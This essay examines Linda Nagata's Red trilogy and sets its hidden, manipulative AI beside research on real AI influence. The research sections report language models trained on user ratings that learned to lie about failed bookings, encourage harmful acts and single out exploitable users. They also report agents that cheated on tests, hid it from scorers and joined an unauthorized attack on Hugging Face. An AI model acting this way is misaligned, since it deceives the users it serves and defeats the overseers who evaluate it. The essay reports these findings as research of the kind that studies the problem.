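Later events favor interference over neglect. Neglect could explain a failed refueling order, but not the campaign of murder and sabotage that Nicoll (2016) describes in *A Thief in the Night*. He says the squad's new commanders have information about this campaign, which would benefit a tiny minority, and he hints that a thing, not a person, is running it. In reviews on the Goodreads page for *Funkstille*, the German edition of *Going Dark*, Michael Hicks describes competing rogue AIs that may be offshoots of the Red, and another reader says various powers are using smaller, local AIs to influence the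 Red.

### What the Red might be

On the most generous account, the Red is a guardian against extinction. This fits the warhead missions and the squad's name, and a pattern Shelley has noticed in the Arctic supports a broader version of it. Drilling operations there suffer constant software failures and missing deliveries, but when a well blew out the previous summer, everything arrived on time and workers sealed it within seventy-two hours. Shelley concludes that the Red wants to protect the Arctic. One of Glover's mercenaries has heard about the same failures and thinks the place is cursed, but that wouldn't explain the efficient cleanup.

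But a guardian of humanity should have tried harder to prevent Coma Day. The Red may also be guarding itself, since a nuclear war would wreck the Cloud. Goodreads reviewer Lindsay says the squad destroys threats to civilization or to the Red. In most of these missions, it would be hard to tell which of the two was threatened.

The theory that the Red began as a marketing program explains its skill with individuals and may also hint at its aim. Michael Burnam-Fink, also on Goodreads, liked the suggestion that it wants to give people happy endings, and thought Nagata could have done more with it. This would fit with managed chaos, because a program built to give customers what they want might give a frustrated idealist a world to save. It is harder to reconcile with Lissa's death or with an oil well. The Red's origin also doesn't establish its present aim, since software can come to pursue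 things its makers never intended, as some real systems have.

Shelley's idea that the Red has parts at odds with one another explains the most about *Going Dark*. One part could choose a mission while another failed to support it. Its weakness is that it can explain any failure by adding another part, and it doesn't show what any of the parts want. The idea is compatible with a marketing origin, and it makes "guardian" and "moderator" seem to describe the combined effect the Red's activity sometimes has, more than its motives.

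Shelley finds it hard to accept that a failure might just be a failure. While chasing Glover, he reaches a small research station and is astonished to find Vasquez there. He doesn't believe in coincidence, so he suspects the Red of bringing him there, perhaps to talk her out of her plans. If so, the Red chose a poor way to do it, because he steals her helicopter and she tells him to go to hell.

### Exposure, disconnection, escape and capture

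Vasquez no longer wears a skullcap and never had a skullnet put in. She offers to have Shelley's wiring removed, and he turns her down, as he did when his uncle raised the idea in *The Trials*. Far Beyond Reality's *The Trials by Linda Nagata* (2015) points to his dependence on the "emo drip" that evens out his moods, which makes it hard to say how free that refusal is. Disconnection protects Vasquez from planted feelings, but the Red can still use forged orders and altered schedules to send armed men to her door.

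Vasquez plans to leave for Mars and has bought into a privately funded, one-way expedition. Shelley had hoped she would use her money to build a refuge beyond the Red's influence. Delphi is her business partner, and a Goodreads reader includes her in the Mars plan. In an early synopsis on the publisher's page for Nagata's novel, Shelley's missions take him into orbit and into conflict with Delphi and Vasquez, who are determined to escape the Red. The finished book keeps only some of this. Hicks says the story stays on Earth, and Nagata's own later synopsis doesn't mention orbit or an escape. In the early synopsis, both women also believe Shelley is dead, but in the book Vasquez tells him that Delphi never believed it and has been looking for him.

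Distance would make it harder for the Red to steer people on Mars directly, since a radio signal takes at least three minutes to get there. But it wouldn't keep out a program that traveled in the ship's computers, and the colonists would depend on computers for air. Vasquez would also be relying on another hidden power to escape the Red, because the dragons are paying for much of the expedition.

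Hiding on Earth may be even riskier. Shelley warns her that everyone now has to be visible, and that if she keeps her secrets too close, "some jackboot like me will kick in your door". Sigil's owners kept the Red out of their laboratories, which is why it sent the squad. Anyone who gains privacy from the Red risks looking like a threat to the world.

Exposure turns out badly in both books. In *The Trials*, rumors of the Red become public and set off more violence, and Browning notes that more people then want to control it. In *Going Dark*, someone exposes the squad. Nicoll blames a disgruntled member and Burnam-Fink blames an intelligence contractor, though they may mean the same person. The army takes the soldiers back and sends them on new missions, so exposure changes who gives the orders but does not free the soldiers from control.

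The Red's most ambitious and dangerous opponents want to capture it. According to Lightspeed, the squad learns that others can fool and even control the Red, and that some of them hope to use it to rule the world. They would keep all its means of influence and use them for their own ends. Nicoll is uncomfortable that this leaves inhuman minds as everyone else's main defense against oligarchs.

According to a Goodreads reviewer called Charles, Shelley eventually realizes that he has lost his free will, leaves the Red's service and ends up with Delphi, at least for now. Leaving is the most hopeful thing he does in the last book, although the argument about his feelings applies to this decision as much as to any other.

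### Complaints about the ending

Many readers wanted more than that. *'Going Dark' by Linda Nagata* (2019) calls the ending sudden and says the trilogy never answers its own questions about AI. Lightspeed's column asks what the Red's endgame is and why it chose Shelley. On Goodreads, Tim Hicks thought that after some 1,400 pages readers should find out what Nagata thinks the Red is, though he suspected that any answer would have left her with no good options. These readers may still have liked the book, since about two-thirds of its nearly 1,600 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars.

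siderite.dev's *The Trials (The Red #2) and Going Dark (The Red #3)* complains that constant brain stimulation disconnects Shelley's feelings from the reader's. Shelley keeps going on missions that others force on him and then decides they were his duty, which reminds the reviewer of Stockholm syndrome. Far Beyond Reality has nearly the opposite reaction to *The Trials*, counting the contrast between the public's idea of robotic soldiers and Shelley's very human trauma among the series' greatest strengths.

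Nagata told Liptak that *Going Dark* was the hardest of the three books to write and that she kept replotting it. She said science fiction writers are tempted to push past plausibility toward something "essentially spiritual", but she wanted to stay with the reality of combat and what it does to a soldier. That is a good reason not to have the Red appear at the end and explain itself, since a man in Shelley's position would never get such an explanation and couldn't trust it if he did. It is a weaker excuse for the abruptness, because soldiers capture documents and question prisoners, and Nagata could have let Shelley find out more about why the Red picked him without leaving his point of view.

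The distance that siderite.dev objects to is a real drawback, but it is inherent in the subject. When Shelley's confidence vanishes on the ice, readers who shared it a moment earlier have to wonder what it was.

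## How the Red compares with real AI influence on people

### Nagata's own view

Nagata has talked about real AI only occasionally, mostly while promoting her books. She told Neal in 2013 that being "linked in" is neither good nor bad in itself, and that what matters is how we use a technology, "or how we allow other people to use it to influence us". Her remark applies better to the army's skullcaps than to the Red, because people decide what the skullcaps are for.

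Two years later she told Liptak that "strong", or conscious, AI looked as far away as ever, although people were already meeting systems that were "not conscious, but still very clever". In *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle*, Nagata (2015) said that the transformation in the standard plot, where a program becomes self-aware and starts acting like a human, isn't very useful from a practical point of view. In *10 Questions with Nebula Award Winner @LindaNagata* (2017), she listed AI, big data, oligarchs and surveillance among the things that had been science fiction a few years earlier.

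Nagata has said little since. In *The breakout novel that wasn't* (2025), she wrote that she had been looking over *First Light* again and that it had "held up almost too well". She had just called the book very political and cynical, and she didn't mention AI, so it would be a stretch to read this as a comment on chatbots.

Nagata's 2015 distinction between influence and consciousness is still useful. Real AI systems can influence people whether or not they are conscious, and researchers have since measured some of that influence.

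### Manipulation nobody asked for

One theory in the novels is that the Red began as a marketing program, in which case software built to please people ended up steering them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried something similar on a small scale. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model (a program that generates text) that already had safety training, and trained it further to earn thumbs-up ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model toward replies that had earned a thumbs up and away from those that had earned a thumbs down.

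In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users gave bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, which resembled therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, even though the safety training pushed the other way.

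The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward bad advice. The model learned to identify those users from background details about their character and kept giving sensible advice to the other 98%. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before the training. The Red also seems to choose particular people, and a general inspection of its behavior might likewise reveal no problem.

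The behavior most like the Red's appeared after an attempted fix. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. This is a nudge in the novels' sense. A user who stayed home would probably blame the weather and never learn that the booking tool was broken.

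The researchers also let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer. If the Red had explained itself at the end of *Going Dark*, as some readers wanted, its explanation might have had the same problems.

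The obvious weakness is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to exploit. They concede that one of their settings, in which users who took harmful advice always enjoyed the result, was unrealistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later provided some evidence from real users. It looked at ratings that people gave to conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than average. A developer who trained on raw user ratings would therefore reward some of these conversations, though the finding doesn't show that training has made Claude manipulative.

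In both cases, though, a person chose what to reward. Nobody involved wanted a booking agent that lied, but someone made thumbs-up ratings the goal, and someone could change that goal. The characters in the trilogy don't know what the Red is optimizing or whether anyone chose its goal.

### How far a conversation moves people

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

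In a typical condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained. These are large effects for nine minutes of text, but shifting someone's answer on a rating scale is a much smaller influence than making them join an illegal mission.

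The Red knows Shelley intimately and seems to tailor everything to him, but in this study tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. Telling the model to give lots of facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the most persuasive setup, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got nearly 30% of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model explicitly told to make things up did no better.

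Personal knowledge may still be useful for influence. The models had a participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. The Red has years of consumer data and a direct reading of Shelley's mood. It also chooses whom to approach and when, which the experiments left to chance.

The models in that study are now well over a year old. A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested this might happen, since no human can produce that much information that fast. They also doubted that people would sit through long political arguments with a machine unless they were paid to. That is probably the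 main limit on this kind of persuasion, but it doesn't apply to the Red, which can influence Shelley without his attention.

### Who notices

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out what happens in ordinary use. They used a language model to rate each conversation so nobody had to read it. Since they couldn't see users' real values, they mostly measured the potential for harm, such as Claude confirming a delusion or users handing over their moral judgments and personal decisions.

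Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind ranged from under 1% in conversations about software development to about 8% in those about relationships and lifestyle. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could have confused many moderate cases with severe ones.

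The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found that some users regretted sending a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted. A summary of about fifty such cases, which paraphrases users to protect their privacy, includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "like playing someone else's game". These results are directly relevant to Shelley because one of his soldiers said that King David played his own game, while these users had found that they weren't playing theirs.

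Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly didn't regret anything. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them went on believing. One likely reason for the difference is that a partner who receives a bad message is hurt or blocks the sender, which leads the sender to reconsider. Someone with a false belief may never get such clear feedback, especially if they count every new event as confirmation.

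This supports the novels' central point that people can't be relied on to notice when a conviction came from outside. But most of the Claude users had asked for validation or instructions, often repeatedly, and rarely pushed back, so they weren't victims of a hidden campaign. The closest parallel in the trilogy may be Shelley, who knows what the skullnet does to him and refuses to give it up.

### Agents that organized themselves

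Shelley suspects that the Red is emergent. There was little to compare that with in 2013, but in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, did two things nobody had told them to do. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on tests, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

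Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how two staff from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

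A large group of programs can therefore develop a shared project that nobody ordered, even when the motive is only to get a good grade. That makes the Red's supposed origin more believable than when Nagata wrote the book. It gives weaker support to what the Red does next, because the agents mainly influenced each other and attacked computers. Investigators could also read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, while the officials in Nagata's vignette about the National Security Council have only one dead engineer and a general's intuition to go on.

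### Detecting a two-point nudge

Suppose people split evenly between A and B until an AI nudges them toward A, and then 52% choose A. Nobody could detect the nudge from a single decision, since half the people would have chosen A anyway.

It would show up in a large enough experiment with two groups, one nudged and one left alone. A researcher has to accept some risk of error, and the usual choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect (80% "power"). Those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

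n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The experiment therefore needs about 19,600 people in total. The formula squares the size of the nudge, so smaller nudges require far more people. A one-point nudge would take about 39,000 people in each group, while a ten-point nudge would take fewer than 400.

The same numbers show how often Shelley's worry would be justified. Out of 10,000 nudged people, 5,200 choose A, and if the nudge never pushes anyone the other way, 5,000 of them would have done so anyway. Someone who chose A can't tell whether the nudge changed their choice, but the chance that it did is only 200 in 5,200, or one in 26. A person under constant influence of this kind can therefore be right nearly every time to call a decision their own, even though whoever is doing the nudging still gets 200 more people to choose A.

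Targeting makes influence harder to detect. If an AI left 98% of people alone and pushed the other 2% so hard that all of them chose A, the average would rise by only one point, and a researcher comparing whole populations would again need about 39,000 people per group. A researcher who already knew which 2% to look at could find the effect with a few dozen. The army had that advantage when it examined Shelley's implants, because it was looking at one particular man.

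The bigger problem in the novels is finding a comparison group outside the Red's reach, since almost everybody depends on the Cloud. Even Vasquez, who gave up her skullcap, is within its reach, and she differs from Shelley in too many other ways. The army could take the caps away from randomly chosen squads for a few months, but that would also remove the army's own mood control, so any difference between the squads could be due to either the Red or the army. The Red might also notice the experiment and stop intervening until it was over.

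Real companies are much better placed to measure a chatbot's influence on people. They can give two versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results, and they keep records. Outsiders usually can't run these experiments or see the records without the company's help.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Red's most important advantage is the hardware in Shelley's head. All the persuasion and disempowerment results above come from text, which a person can stop reading. A chatbot can flatter or misinform, but it can't make someone certain of an ambush by stimulating their brain. Those results are therefore a poor guide to what a skullnet could do, and they don't show that anything like Shelley's hunches is possible.

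The Red also works everywhere at once, apparently as one system with continuing plans. Claude's 1.5 million conversations add up to a great deal of influence, but nobody has shown that they serve a common purpose. A chatbot that moves many users in various directions by agreeing with each of them is a different problem from a hidden planner that moves everyone toward one goal.

Finally, the Red is very good at its job, even allowing for the Arctic raid. When Williams and colleagues tried in 2024 to train manipulation over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and the model got no more harmful. The agents of July 2026 kept up a joint effort for days. But even they went to great lengths to hide their cheating from the scorer because, according to Greenblatt, they wrongly believed it would fail them for it. The Red makes mistakes too, but it has hidden from most of the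 world while directing soldiers and aircraft and issuing forged orders on several continents.

### Is science fiction a bad guide?

Some critics would call the comparison a mistake. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (SFRA Review, January 2024), Walton argues that recent science fiction is generally a poor place to think about AI. Most AI in use today is machine learning, in which people fit a statistical model to large amounts of data and make decisions at every stage. In his view, writers have largely ignored this and kept asking the last century's questions, such as whether a machine can feel, rebel or become a god.

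Walton compares the genre to a charismatic, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field but corrects the people who have. He calls the result "Disinformative Anticipatory-Residual Knowledge", or DARK. He warns that a story can make a common misunderstanding seem credible by making it true within its own world. One of his examples is a story about a language model that contains the full text of everything it has read, which real models generally don't.

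He doesn't mention Nagata, and his examples are mostly short stories, but part of his criticism applies to the trilogy. Nobody designed the Red, so it has no makers to question. The contractors and marketers who might have built its ancestors drop out of the story, and the characters end up debating whether it is God. Every real case involved a company with a training goal, which a reader coming from the trilogy might forget to ask about.

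Walton makes a partial exception for stories about surveillance, platforms and rule by algorithm, which don't depend on a machine becoming conscious. Much of the trilogy is this kind of story. Nagata spends far more time on who pays for the equipment and what it records than on the Red's inner life, and she shares his impatience with the self-aware computer. He also complains that people forget the Cloud is a physical thing that somebody has to build and run, but Nagata doesn't forget this in the Coma Day chapters.

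Defenders of the genre usually say it was never meant as prediction. In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, Liu, a science fiction writer, calls it mythology, which lasts because it supplies metaphors to think with. That doesn't really answer Walton, who complains that the metaphors are misleading. The introduction to the Atlantic Council's 2015 anthology of stories about future war offers a better reply. It recommends such stories for the problems they reveal, but tells readers to challenge the writers' conclusions and refute them if they can.

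The Red illustrates fairly well a problem that some of Claude's users really have, which is recognizing when a conviction came from outside themselves. But the trilogy also suggests that the influence would come from a hidden intelligence with access to the brain, and on current evidence that is the wrong place to look first. A reader who took only that idea from the books might worry about implants and overlook the influence of a chatbot they had asked five times in one evening whether they were right to be angry with their sister.
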